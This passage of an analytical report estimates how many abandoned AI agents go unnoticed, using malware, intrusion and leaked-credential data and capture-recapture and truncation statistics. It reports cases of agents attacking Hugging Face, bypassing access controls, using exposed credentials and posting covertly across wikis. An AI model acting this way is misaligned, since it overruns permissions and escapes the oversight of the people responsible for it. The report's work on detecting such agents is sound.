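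In ten other countries, authorities used a tool that Sekoia had built. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the tool sent 59,475 clean-up programs to 5,539 internet addresses, nearly 11 per address. Several machines may share an address, and some machines were probably reinfected. Aimé and Meslay point out that the deletion command cleans the computer but not an infected USB drive.

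### What Conficker's decline implies

Conficker kept spreading for well over a year after researchers took over its control addresses. In the typical country, infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. Asghari and colleagues put the median decline at 37 percent a year, ranging from about 23 percent in the slowest countries to more than 50 percent in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

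A rough check gives a similar answer. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* put the network at well over 6 million machines in spring 2010. Falling from there to nearly a million by September 2014 means shrinking by about a third each year, though the two counts may not use the same method.

A decline of 37 percent a year is about 3.8 percent a month. At that constant rate, a machine infected at the peak would stay infected for another 2.1 years on average. In the slowest countries the average would be nearly four years.

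Two corrections would change this estimate in opposite directions. The 37 percent is a net figure, because some machines were still catching the worm while others got rid of it. If new infections added 10 percent to the total each year, the average infection would last about 1.8 years. But a machine can also leave the count without anyone noticing the worm, because Microsoft's removal tool cleaned it automatically or the owner bought a new computer. If half of the machines that left the count did so in these ways, people would notice only about 2 percent of infections a month. The average wait would then be more than four years if nothing else ended the infection.

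The second correction is probably the larger one. In many countries the number of infected machines fell more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista, Conficker's main targets. People with infected machines seem to have replaced their computers later than average, and much of the decline in infections may be due to old computers going out of use. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some of the last infections may be on forgotten devices with built-in computers, which have no regular user.

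Several countries set up national centres that passed infection data to internet providers so that the providers could warn their customers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up faster than others. Some providers may have ignored the data because the worm no longer had an operator and seemed harmless. Two North American providers that did warn customers said that some customers repeatedly ignored the messages and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

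Conficker also had features that most agents lack. It hid by switching off Windows updates and antivirus programs and by blocking security websites. It ran on the victim's electricity and internet connection, so it needed no account, access key or payment that could lapse. The closest equivalent is an abandoned agent that runs a free model on a forgotten home computer. An agent that calls a commercial model will probably stop much sooner.

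### Intruders in company networks

When a company finds an intruder in its network, it often hires investigators to work out when the break-in happened. Security firms call the time from break-in to discovery the dwell time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the firm's 2025 investigations, up from 11 a year earlier. Unlike a server audit, dwell time measures duration directly. Discovery is also close to "noticed" as defined for agents, because it means someone has recognised an intrusion.

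The delay depends on who discovers the intrusion. The company found the first evidence itself in 52 percent of cases, an outsider told it in 34 percent, and the attacker told it in 14 percent. An article on longform.social about the same report gives a median delay of nine days when the company found the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider did. Attackers who get in touch usually do so to demand money. In ransomware cases, where the attacker locks up the victim's files, 44 percent of victims learned of the break-in this way. An abandoned agent has no ransom to collect, so the 14-day median includes a kind of discovery that will rarely happen with agents.

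Intruders who want to stay have much longer dwell times. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get hired for remote jobs. These workers are the intruders most like an abandoned agent inside a company, because they do ordinary work through accounts the company gave them. Using a valid password to do the job sets off no alarm. However, their managers talk to them, which gives the company chances to notice something wrong that it wouldn't have with an agent.

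Where an intruder hides also affects how long an intrusion lasts. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden entry point that attackers install on devices that cannot run standard security software, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, and Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, warns in *M-Trends 2026* that these companies cannot see how such an intruder got in. Anyone who uses old logs to work out when an agent was abandoned will have the same difficulty.

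#### Intrusions that nobody found

Mandiant investigates only intrusions that someone has discovered and that a company has asked it to investigate. Suppose that 100 intrusions take place and companies eventually discover 60 of them, with a median time to discovery of 14 days. Companies have then found 30 intrusions by day 14, but the median for all 100 is the time it takes to find 50, or five-sixths of the 60. At a constant discovery rate, that takes about 36 days. It would take longer in practice, because some of the discovered intrusions last many months. If companies discover fewer than half of all intrusions, the median for all of them is undefined, because most are never discovered.

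Counting every discovery in a year avoids the length-biased sampling that makes long cases look too common in a server audit, because a two-week case and a two-year case each count once. But if intrusions are becoming more frequent, recent ones make up too much of the year's discoveries, and they can only have short dwell times. The number of agents is growing fast, so this bias would probably be stronger in a similar study of agents.

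Security teams also have software that looks for intruders, and Hugging Face's staff detected the agents that attacked it in only about a week. The invoice agent would trigger few of those alarms. Mandiant's overall median is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly a company would notice an abandoned agent that breaks into systems or moves large amounts of data, but it is far too short for one that keeps doing its old job.

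### Credentials that still work years later

Every agent depends on credentials such as passwords or access keys, so their lifespan helps to show how long an abandoned agent could keep its access, even though a credential does nothing until someone uses it. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans the changes that programmers publish on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. It tests whether some of the credentials it finds still work, and retests them in later years.

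*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of the credentials GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and over 64 percent still worked in January 2026. About 8 percent of the credentials still working in January 2025 therefore stopped working within a year. If that rate stayed the same, the surviving credentials would last another 12 years on average.

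More recent leaks show a much faster initial decline:

| Year GitGuardian found the credential | Share still working |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

By the retest in January 2026, 23 percent of the credentials leaked in 2025 had stopped working. The 2025 credentials had been public for about six months on average, if leaks were spread evenly over the year. Owners who replace a leaked credential seem to do it early, and most of the others never do. The removal rate for leaked credentials therefore falls steeply with time, while Conficker's stayed nearly constant for almost four years.

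Abandoned agents are probably more like forgotten credentials than like computers infected with a worm. Old computers break down or get replaced at a fairly steady pace, whether or not anyone has noticed the worm. Somebody has to decide to replace a credential, and a person who hasn't done it within a year probably has a reason or has left. An abandoned agent that has survived its first year may likewise be much harder to notice than a new one. If so, an average based on early discoveries would underestimate how long agents go unnoticed.

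#### A working credential isn't an unnoticed one

GitGuardian emails the programmer as soon as it finds a credential in public code, and it sent 2.5 million of these emails in 2025. Many owners of the credentials that still work must have received a warning. Some will have ignored it, but others may have left the credential in place because several systems used it and replacing it could have broken them. GitGuardian concludes that the main difficulty is replacing credentials after someone has found them. The 64 percent is therefore a poor measure of how long anything goes unnoticed.

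These figures are more useful as evidence about silent ends, because they suggest that many credentials won't expire for years unless someone acts. Credentials that never leaked may last even longer, because nobody sends their owners a warning. However, the sample leans towards long-lived credentials, since an access key that expires after an hour would rarely still work by the time anyone found and tested it.

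The host may also hold other working keys. GitGuardian examined data that attackers had stolen from 6,943 computers and found 33,185 different credentials. At least 3,760 of them still worked, about one for every two machines. An agent whose own key had expired might find another on its host, much as one of the Codex sessions did.

In a separate project, GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations. Fewer than 10 percent replied. The researchers then contacted the companies that had issued the certificates, and those companies cancelled them all. A model provider or hosting company could similarly stop an abandoned agent without its owner's help.

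### Unattended cloud projects

The busy but ownerless cloud projects that Google's tool flags closely resemble abandoned agents. Such a project may still run programs, receive data and add to the company's monthly bill. It isn't hidden, and an administrator can find it in a list.

Google's published work does not include a rate for unattended projects. Melnyk and Inamov counted thousands of them in some organisations, but did not report the total number of projects, which is needed to calculate a share, or when each unattended project lost its owner.

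Companies that use the tool could work out a duration fairly easily, because their staff records show when the last owner left and their administrators know when they acted on the recommendation. That duration would be the best available comparison for a busy agent inside a company, as long as the study covered projects that ended before anyone switched on the tool. Otherwise the dates would mainly reflect when the company bought or enabled the tool.

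### Choosing a comparison group

The groups with usable figures give very different answers. The table converts each figure to a monthly rate, assuming that the rate is constant.

| Group | Published figure | Monthly rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion that the company discovers itself | Median 9 days | 90% | 13 days |
| Intrusion that an outsider reports | Median 25 days | 57% | 36 days |
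| Spies and North Korean IT workers | Median 122 days | 16% | 6 months |
| BRICKSTORM cases | Average 393 days | 7% | 13 months |
| Conficker infections after the peak | Down 37% a year | 4% | 2.1 years |
| Leaked credentials from 2022 | Down about 8% a year | 0.7% | 12 years |

The invoice agent could belong to several of these groups. It runs without an operator, like Conficker. It also acts inside a company's systems without anyone's current approval, like an intruder, and it relies on a credential that nobody has cancelled. Depending on the group, it could be expected to go unnoticed for two weeks or twelve years. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem, in which a single case belongs to many groups with different rates and the case doesn't determine which rate to use.

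It is better to compare an abandoned agent with things that are found in the same way. If people will only notice the agent by going through a list, its estimated discovery rate should come from other things people find by going through lists, even if those things look nothing like an agent. The common advice to use the narrowest group with good statistics doesn't help much here, because nobody has good statistics for ownerless programs that email suppliers.

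The next table compares the groups on the features that affect who could notice them.

| | Acts | Spends money | Leaves traces others read | Tries to hide | Has an owner | What the source gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comatose server | No | Steady running cost | No | No | Yes | Prevalence |
| PlugX | Yes | No | Only in the sinkhole's log | Yes | The computer does, the malware doesn't | Prevalence |
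| Conficker | Yes | No | Only in the sinkhole's log | Yes | The computer does, the malware doesn't | Prevalence over time, which implies a duration |
| Intruder | Yes | Rarely | Security logs | Yes | An attacker directs it | Duration, for discovered cases |
| Leaked credential | Only if someone uses it | Only if someone uses it | Yes, in public code | No | Often | Share still working, by age |
| Unattended cloud project | Sometimes | Yes | Bills and administrators' lists | No | Often not | Neither |
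| Dormant agent | No | No | No | No | No | Prevalence at two thresholds |
| Quiet agent | A little | A little | Rarely | No | No | Neither |
| Busy agent | Yes | Yes | Often | No | No | Neither |

Idle servers and virtual machines remain the best match for dormant agents, because people find all of them by checking an inventory. Evidence from leaked credentials also suggests that a dormant agent's access may outlast any reasonable guess about its idle time. That evidence shouldn't be used to estimate how quickly people notice dormant agents, because so many owners of leaked credentials already know about the leak.

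Conficker is the closest comparison for quiet agents. Its infections declined by roughly 2 to 6 percent a month across countries. Conficker hid itself, which made it harder to notice than an agent, but some of the decline came from automatic removal, so the rate overstates how quickly people noticed it. The comparison suits an agent that costs its host almost nothing and sends no messages. A monthly bill would give somebody a regular chance to question the agent, a chance Conficker's victims did not have.

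Intruders are a fair comparison for a busy agent that breaks into systems or triggers security software. For a busy agent that works inside a company with valid credentials, the 122 days for North Korean IT workers seems a better starting point than the overall median of 14 days, though that figure comes from people who were deliberately deceiving their employers and includes only those who were caught.

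None of the groups is a good comparison for an agent that openly does useful work for people outside the company. Malware and intruders avoid being seen, while the invoice agent signs its emails and sends suppliers correct queries. Neither Mandiant nor the Conficker researchers measured how often people who receive such emails ask who is responsible. The groups are also a poor comparison for an agent that pays from its own cryptocurrency wallet, because no company receives its bill and no employer gave it an account.

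## How to estimate the number of unnoticed abandoned agents

Dormant, quiet and busy agents each need a different comparison group, so an estimate has to treat them separately and add up the results. The steps are:

1. Choose which agents to count and which stage counts as noticed.
2. Estimate how many agents lose their operator each month.
3. Split that number into dormant, quiet and busy agents.
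4. Give each class a notice rate and a silent-end rate.
5. Divide each class's monthly number by the sum of its two rates.
6. Add up the classes.
7. Repeat with low and high values, and report a range.

### Why the two rates add

Step 5 is Little's law with an average stay that depends on both rates. Let U be the number of unnoticed abandoned agents in one class, n the notice rate and s the silent-end rate. Each month people notice n × U of them, and another s × U stop before anyone notices. If U is steady, these departures must equal a, the number that operators abandon each month:

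a = (n + s) × U, so U = a / (n + s)

An agent stays in the count for an average of 1/(n + s) months, where n is the monthly notice rate and s is the monthly silent-end rate. With a notice rate of 0.10 and a silent-end rate of 0.15, the average stay is four months. It would be ten months if agents left only by being noticed, and almost seven if they left only by ending silently. The combined average is shorter than either because an agent leaves when the first of the two happens. Noticing accounts for 0.10/0.25, or 40 percent, of departures, and silent ends account for the other 60 percent.

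Up to now the notice rate has been a chance per month, which can't exceed 100 percent. For agents that people find within days, a continuous rate is easier to use. A rate of 1.8 per month means an average wait of 1/1.8 months, or about 17 days. A monthly chance p converts to a rate of −ln(1 − p), so 10 percent becomes 0.105 and 90 percent becomes 2.3. The two are nearly equal when the chance is small. A median wait of M months gives a rate of 0.69/M.

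### What to count

A notice rate for one stage is wrong for another. For DseWiki, using the moderator's 9 days instead of the roughly 95 days outsiders took to recognise the agents would make the notice rate about ten times too high. Mandiant's dwell times end roughly at recognition, while Conficker's figures end at removal.

It is hard to decide what to count as one agent. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx and colleagues counted about 18,000 posts and more than 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves. The number of names could differ from the number of agents, because an agent that changed its name would be counted twice and agents that picked the same name would be counted as one.

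Registrations are an even worse unit. The security firm Wiz found that anyone could read the main database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Particle.news' *Researchers Expose Open Database, Impersonation and Malware on AI‑Only Network Moltbook*, the database held about 1.5 million bot passwords, but Wiz put the number of people behind the accounts at about 17,000. That is almost 90 registrations per person. Wiz also showed that a script could register huge numbers of agents in minutes. Most of the registered accounts may never have had a running program behind them. If 1 percent of agents lose their owners each month, counting registrations gives 15,000 abandoned agents a month, while counting one agent per person gives 170.

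A company can sensibly count each set of instructions with its own credentials and its own schedule or trigger as one agent. Temporary helpers that an agent starts and closes within a task don't count separately, but a job it leaves running does.

### How many agents lose their operator

The rate at which agents are abandoned is the input with the least evidence, and the estimate is proportional to it. If the true rate is three times the guess, the true number of unnoticed agents is three times the estimate.

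A company can estimate how many agents are abandoned each month by multiplying the number in use by the share whose operators leave or change jobs that month, and then by the share of those agents that nobody takes over. If a company has 10,000 agents, 1.5 percent of them lose their operator each month, and nobody really takes over 40 percent of those, then 60 agents a month become abandoned. The company can get the first two numbers from its agent inventory and staff records. It has to ask people for the third, because the records may name a manager who has never heard of the agent. Writing to everyone who inherited an agent last month and asking what it does would give a usable figure in a week.

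Failed trials add to the inflow of abandoned agents. At the 31 percent rate in Cequence's survey, a company that starts 50 trials a month would stop about 15 of them, but only those that leave a working agent behind count.

Hobbyists leave no record of when they lose interest, so an estimate could treat their agents as abandoned after, say, 90 days without an instruction. The cutoff is arbitrary, but the rates must use the same one. An agent that runs out of credit 60 days after its last instruction is never counted, so the silent-end rate must be calculated only from agents still running at 90 days.

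If the number of unnoticed agents is steady, operators must abandon at least as many agents each month as people discover, and more if some agents stop running before anyone notices them.

### Dividing the inflow into classes

The split between dormant and busy agents has to describe agents at the moment they lose their operator, so an inventory is a poor source for it. An inventory is a snapshot, so it contains too many of the agents that stay longest, here the dormant ones, and hardly any busy ones. Arrakis found that 76 percent of enabled agents had not run in 60 days, but that figure would overstate the dormant share of newly abandoned agents.

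A company can get the inflow to each class from the records that gave it the overall inflow, by checking what each agent did in the month before its operator left. It can also take an inventory and multiply the number of agents in each class by the rate at which they leave it. If a class has 14,000 agents and they leave at a rate of 0.10 a month, it must be taking in 1,400 a month.

Agents also change class, so the calculation can count a dormant agent's restart as a departure from one class and an arrival in another.

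### What the evidence implies for the rates

The comparison groups give these rough monthly rates, after conversion.

| Class | Rate | Evidence | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Notice and silent end together | Arrakis's counts at 60 and 180 days, with no growth or yearly doubling | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| Quiet | Notice | Conficker in the slowest countries; a guess that someone questions one monthly bill in ten | 0.02 to 0.10 |
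| Quiet | Silent end | A card with two years left; $200 of credit at $1.50 a day | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Busy | Notice | Mandiant's medians of 122 and 14 days | 0.17 to 1.5 |
| Busy | Silent end | A card with two years left; $200 of credit at $15 a day | 0.04 to 2.3 |

The dormant figure is the only one that comes from agents, but Arrakis counted agents that had not run, whether or not they still had an operator. Its percentages also give only the total rate at which agents leave the stock, including those that a colleague started using again. This doesn't affect the estimate of the stock's size, because the division uses only the total rate.

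The quiet and busy ranges are based on other kinds of program and on arithmetic about payment. OpenAI turns on automatic top-ups by default, which suggests that the lower silent-end rate applies to agents that use its models.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose operators on a large platform abandon 2,000 agents a month, of which 1,400 are dormant, 400 quiet and 200 busy.

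| Class | Abandoned per month | Notice rate | Silent-end rate | Average stay | Unnoticed at any time | People notice per month | End silently per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 1,400 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 months | 14,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Quiet | 400 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 4 months | 1,600 | 160 | 240 |
| Busy | 200 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 15 days | 100 | 180 | 20 |
| All | 2,000 | | | 7.9 months | 15,700 | 1,040 | 960 |

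Busy agents make up less than 1 percent of the unnoticed agents but about 17 percent of the monthly discoveries, so an administrator who judged only from discovered cases would greatly overestimate how common busy agents are. About 48 percent of all the agents end without anyone noticing them, so no list of discoveries would include them.

The average stay of 7.9 months does not describe any one class. Dormant agents typically stay longer, and busy ones are gone in about two weeks. If nothing else stopped the agents, people would take 16 months on average to notice one, because they would take 20 months to notice the dormant agents and 10 to notice the quiet ones. "How long abandoned agents go unnoticed" could mean either average.

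The two-year duration that seems plausible for idle servers would give 2,000 × 24, or 48,000 unnoticed agents, about three times as many. The error is very uneven across the classes:

| Class | Estimate by class | With two years for every agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 14,000 | 33,600 | 2.4 |
| Quiet | 1,600 | 9,600 | 6 |
| Busy | 100 | 4,800 | 48 |

The server duration is wrong by a factor of almost fifty for busy agents. It is less clearly wrong for dormant agents, because two years is compatible with Arrakis's figures if the number of agents has been growing fast. A defender of the server comparison could therefore accept the method and change only the dormant duration to two years. The total would then be 35,300, more than twice the estimate above, though nearly all the extra agents would be doing nothing.

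At the other extreme, using two days for every agent, as the runaway bills might suggest, gives about 130 unnoticed agents in total.

Almost nine in ten abandoned agents are dormant, so the total is a poor headline figure for anyone worried about what they do. It makes sense to report the 1,700 quiet and busy agents separately, because those are the ones that spend money and send messages.

### How wide the range is

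At 2,000 agents a month, the fastest rates in the evidence table give 10,000, 1,212 and 53 agents for the three classes, or about 11,300 in total. The slowest rates give 17,500, 6,667 and 952, or about 25,100. The two-year figure of 48,000 is nearly twice the upper end. It would fall within the range only if the dormant rate could be well below 0.08, which is possible for the reason just given.

The inflow is uncertain too. If it could be anywhere from 1,000 to 4,000, the extremes become about 5,600 and 50,000. That range is probably too wide, because it pairs the lowest inflow with the fastest rates. If the two errors are unrelated, one can take the logarithm of each error factor and combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. The rates put the answer within a factor of 1.5 either side of 16,800 and the inflow puts it within a factor of 2, so together they give a factor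 of about 2.2, or a range of roughly 7,600 to 37,500. The errors may well be related, though. A company with poor records probably has both a high inflow and a slow notice rate, which would widen the range again.

More research on busy agents would hardly narrow this estimate. If they went unnoticed for as long as Mandiant found North Korean IT workers did, their notice rate would be 0.17 instead of 1.8. The number of busy agents would then rise from 100 to about 540, but the total would rise by less than 3 percent. The fivefold increase in busy agents would still matter a great deal to the people who receive their messages.

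The share of agents that end silently is also uncertain. The example assumes that half of the agents that stop being dormant are noticed and the other half end silently. If only a third were noticed, there would still be 14,000 dormant agents, but people would notice 467 a month instead of 700, and silent ends would rise from 48 to about 60 percent of all cases.

### Comparing the estimate with actual discoveries

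A platform can record how many abandoned agents are discovered, but not how many remain unnoticed. If administrators on the imaginary platform notice only 730 abandoned agents a month when the model predicts 1,040, some input is wrong, and either of two very different corrections would remove the discrepancy.

If the inflow falls by 30 percent and the notice rates stay the same, the number of unnoticed agents falls to about 11,000. If the inflow stays the same and all three notice rates halve, the number rises to about 20,800. People notice 730 agents a month in both cases. A company therefore can't tell from discovery counts alone whether it has fewer abandoned agents or has become worse at finding them, and it could easily mistake the second for good news.

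A deliberate search can help to separate them.

### Two searches and their overlap

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching some more. If 40 percent of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40 percent of the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for abandoned agents, as long as two searches cover the same agents over the same period.

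Suppose one team in a company looks for abandoned agents in the bills from model providers and finds 40. A second team, working separately, looks in the login records and finds 30. Twelve agents are on both lists. The first team had found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40 percent, so its own 40 are probably about 40 percent of the total. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number on both. Here N is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. The two teams have seen 58 different agents, so about 42 remain.

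This formula tends to overshoot when the lists are short, and it gives no answer if nothing is on both. The usual remedy is a correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example, this gives 41 × 31 / 13 − 1, or about 97. The standard error formula gives a 95 percent range of about 65 to 130. If two teams found 5 and 4 agents with none in common, Chapman's version would give 29, but that is closer to a rough minimum than an estimate.

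The estimate depends on matching agents correctly across the lists. An agent can easily appear under a project name on a bill and under an account number in a login record. If the teams miss 3 of the 12 matches for this reason, the first formula gives 133.

The two searches must also be independent, and they rarely are. Suppose there are 100 abandoned agents, 50 conspicuous and 50 obscure, and each search finds 60 percent of the conspicuous ones and 10 percent of the obscure ones. Each list then has 35 agents, with about 18.5 on both, and the formula gives 66. The estimate is a third too low because both searches tend to find the same conspicuous agents. If one team instead searches only the sales department and the other only engineering, the lists will share almost nothing and the estimate will be far too high.

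No formula can correct for agents that neither search could have found. If 300 more agents run on employees' own laptops and are paid for with employees' own cards, the estimate is still about 100.

### The overlap between the lists of agent sites

After the DseWiki report, several groups searched for other websites where the same agents had posted. They counted sites rather than agents, and these agents had an operator, but the case is a real example of several searches for traces that someone would rather have known about earlier. Reuters journalists Satter and Seetharaman compared six of these efforts on 9 September. Von Arx's group, Nightingale, found 23 previously unreported sites. CivAI, a Californian non-profit, found 18, and the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff found at least 10. Swarmchasers, the online group that Wiedermann-Möller belongs to, found at least 14, according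 to Axios.

Neither Axios nor Satter and Seetharaman give the number of sites on both the Nightingale and the Swarmchasers lists, though anyone with both lists could count them in an afternoon. Without that number, the list sizes aren't enough to estimate the total. For lists of 23 and 14 sites, Chapman's formula would give a total of 23 if Nightingale had every Swarmchasers site, 44 if the lists shared seven sites, and 89 if they shared three.

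The estimate would still be too low because the searches weren't independent. Many investigators, like Wiedermann-Möller, started from the same clues, matching text or usernames from DseWiki to other sites. They also shared leads. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* passed on other wikis that someone on a different forum had found. Most of the investigators found the same core set of shared wikis, text-storage sites and two universities' link shorteners, but that much overlap would suggest that hardly any sites remained to find only if the searches had been independent. None of the lists would include agents that used other phrases on a site nobody mentioned.

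The searches may also have covered different periods. One of the Nightingale researchers told Nolan that the newer finds pointed to activity both before and after the dates in the group's first report. Some traces no longer exist. DseWiki keeps every edit over 64 characters, but Fractal, another of the sites, keeps only those over 100. A site where agents left only short notes, or where a moderator permanently deleted the pages, could be missing from every list. Von Arx told Reuters that all the estimates were incomplete, which seems right.

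OpenAI's records give a partial check. By 26 September, the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their sites, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. That is more than four times Nightingale's count, so the outside searches probably missed a good deal. But the two numbers measure different things. OpenAI's includes agents that bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials, which people searching wikis for messages would not be looking for. It also counts organisations, while the searchers counted sites, and one person can host several sites. Helmut Leitner, for example, hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis. If OpenAI published the names, the share of Nightingale's sites among them would be a much better guide to what outsiders miss. Abandoned agents have no operator to supply such a list.

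#### More than two lists

With six searches, one can use more than a single overlap. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), an outside reconstruction of how agents coordinated on a third-party wiki, cites two papers by the statistician Anne Chao, one of which deals with animals that are not all equally easy to catch. Her method needs the number of sites that exactly one group found (f₁) and the number that exactly two groups found (f₂). The number that nobody found is then at least about

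f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If many sites turned up in only one search, many others probably turned up in none. Suppose the number of searches that find a given site follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of chance events, with an average x that is higher for sites that are easier to find. Across all sites, the expected number found by no search is the sum of e^(−x), the number found once is the sum of x·e^(−x), and the number found twice is the sum of x²·e^(−x)/2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum can't exceed the first sum times twice the third. Rearranging gives the formula, in which the expected number found by no search is at least the square of the number found once divided by twice the number found twice.

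Suppose six groups found 40 sites between them, 20 of which only one group found and 10 of which exactly two groups found. The formula gives 20² / (2 × 10), or 20 unseen sites. The correction for having only six searches multiplies this by 5/6, which gives about 17, so there are at least 57 sites in total. The method gives a minimum rather than a best guess because it allows for some sites being harder to find. But it doesn't allow for groups copying from each other. Copying makes some sites that only one group would have found look as if several groups found them, so the estimate of unseen sites comes out too low.

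### A search that finds nothing

A company that checks a sample of its agents and finds no abandoned ones may conclude that it has none. How much it can conclude depends on the size of the sample. If a share p of its agents are abandoned, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So with 95 percent confidence,

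p is at most about 3/n

If a company with 12,000 agents checks 300 at random and finds none abandoned, the rule of three implies that up to 1 percent of its agents, or 120, could still be abandoned.

The rule assumes that the checker recognises every abandoned agent in the sample, but she can easily miss one whose sponsor field holds a manager's name. If she recognises only a share d of the abandoned agents she looks at, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). With d at 60 percent, the limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent, or 200 agents. Mixing known abandoned agents into the sample gives an estimate of d, but the estimate is imprecise if the trial is small. If the checker recognises 12 out of 20, the true share could be as low as 36 percent, which would raise the limit to about 330 agents.

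Finding no abandoned agents in a random check is especially weak evidence about busy ones. Suppose the platform in the worked example hosts 100,000 agents. The 100 unnoticed busy ones are 0.1 percent of the total, so a random check of 300 agents would include none of them about three times in four. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 1,000 busy abandoned agents, ten times the real number. Lowering the limit to 100 would require checking 3,000 agents with perfect recognition, or 5,000 with 60 percent recognition. Looking through the largest bills and the accounts that send the most email is a quicker and better way to find busy agents, but it doesn't give a limit because the sample isn't random.

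For the same reason, the rule doesn't apply to most searches that outsiders have made. The Wikimedia Foundation focused its investigation on agents from OpenAI and could look for patterns that other victims had described. It found, among other things, edits to the settings of a citation tool and failed attempts to break into a public note-taking service. Had it found nothing, that would have been only weak evidence that no hobbyist's abandoned agent was present, because such an agent would probably not match those patterns.

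## Where the estimate goes wrong, and how to test it

The worked estimate of 15,700 unnoticed agents assumes that one average rate fits each class, that operators abandon agents at a steady pace, and that each agent stops or is noticed independently of the others. All three assumptions are probably false for real agents, and some of the resulting errors are several times larger than the estimate's stated range.

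### Unequal agents

When abandoned agents have different notice rates, an estimate based on the average rate is too short. Suppose half the agents are conspicuous, with a notice rate of 1 per week, and half are obscure, with a rate of 0.01 per week. The conspicuous agents go unnoticed for one week on average and the obscure ones for 100 weeks, so the overall average is about 50 weeks. The average notice rate is about 0.5 per week, which would suggest an average of only about two weeks.

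A short study leads to a similar error. If someone followed these 100 agents for four weeks, people would notice about 51 of them, and all 100 together would have gone unnoticed for a total of about 245 weeks. Dividing 245 by 51 gives an average wait of less than five weeks. Following them for a year would give 30 weeks, which is still far too low. The warning sign is a notice rate that falls over time. Here it drops from 0.5 per week at the start to under 0.03 after four weeks, because almost all the agents still unnoticed by then are obscure.

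The same thing could happen within a single class. In the worked estimate, dormant agents leave at 0.10 per month. If half of them left at 0.19 and half at 0.01, the average rate would be unchanged, but the number of unnoticed dormant agents would eventually rise from 14,000 to about 73,700. The rise would take decades, so the error would be small at first and grow every year.

An analyst can reduce this error by splitting a class according to what makes its agents noticeable, such as whether anyone outside the company reads their messages. The analyst can also report the share of agents still unnoticed after one, six and twelve months alongside the average. A rate measured on the whole stock of unnoticed agents doesn't have this problem. If operators abandon 100 of these agents every week, about 5,050 are unnoticed at any time and people notice 100 a week. Dividing 5,050 by 100 gives the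 correct average of about 50 weeks.

### Why recent cases look fast

In a list of incidents compiled in December 2026, an agent abandoned in June can have a recorded delay of at most six months. If people will take two years to notice it, it isn't on the list. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it makes recorded delays too short on average. The delays in the 2026 incidents are biased in the same way.

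The table shows how little we can learn from the recorded delays. It covers agents abandoned six months before the list closes and assumes they are noticed at a constant rate.

| True average wait | Share noticed within six months | Average delay on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 2.5 months |
| 12 months | 39% | 2.8 months |
| 24 months | 22% | 2.9 months |
| 60 months | 10% | 3.0 months |

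An analyst using only these delays would need almost 800 recorded cases to distinguish an average wait of one year from an average wait of two years.

The standard correction divides the probability of each recorded delay by the probability of any delay short enough to be on the list. Let f(t) be the probability of a delay of t months and F(τ) the probability of a delay no longer than τ. If an agent was abandoned six months before the list closed and someone noticed it after two months, it contributes f(2)/F(6) instead of f(2). The analyst then picks the notice rate that maximizes the product of these terms. Researchers who study drug side effects have the same problem, because their databases contain only patients who have already had a reaction. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* gives both the uncorrected and corrected versions.

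In *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) applied the correction to 304 people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. The average time from first symptoms to death was 7.1 days in the records, but between 19 and 36 days after correction, depending on the method. The corrected figures were also very uncertain. In the records, 2 percent of people had lived more than 30 days after their first symptoms, while the corrected estimates ranged from 21 to 88 percent.

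Another version of the correction needs only a table of cases by start date and delay. Insurers use such tables to estimate claims that have arisen but haven't been reported yet. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) arranges data breaches by month of occurrence and months of delay. The figures below are invented and show abandoned agents noticed by the end of 2026.

| Abandoned in | Noticed in the same quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later | Total so far |
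|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| April to June | 30 | 15 | 9 | | 54 |
| July to September | 40 | 20 | | | 60 |
| October to December | 60 | | | | 60 |

In the raw totals, people noticed 150 of the 214 agents, or 70 percent, in the quarter of their abandonment. The correction works backwards from the longest delay, and at each step it uses only the rows in which that delay could have appeared:

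- Of the 40 agents in the top row, 4 took three quarters, so 90 percent took less.
- Of the 90 agents in the top two rows that people noticed within two quarters, 15 took exactly two, so 83 percent took less.
- Of the 135 in the top three rows that people noticed within one quarter, 45 took exactly one, so 67 percent took less.

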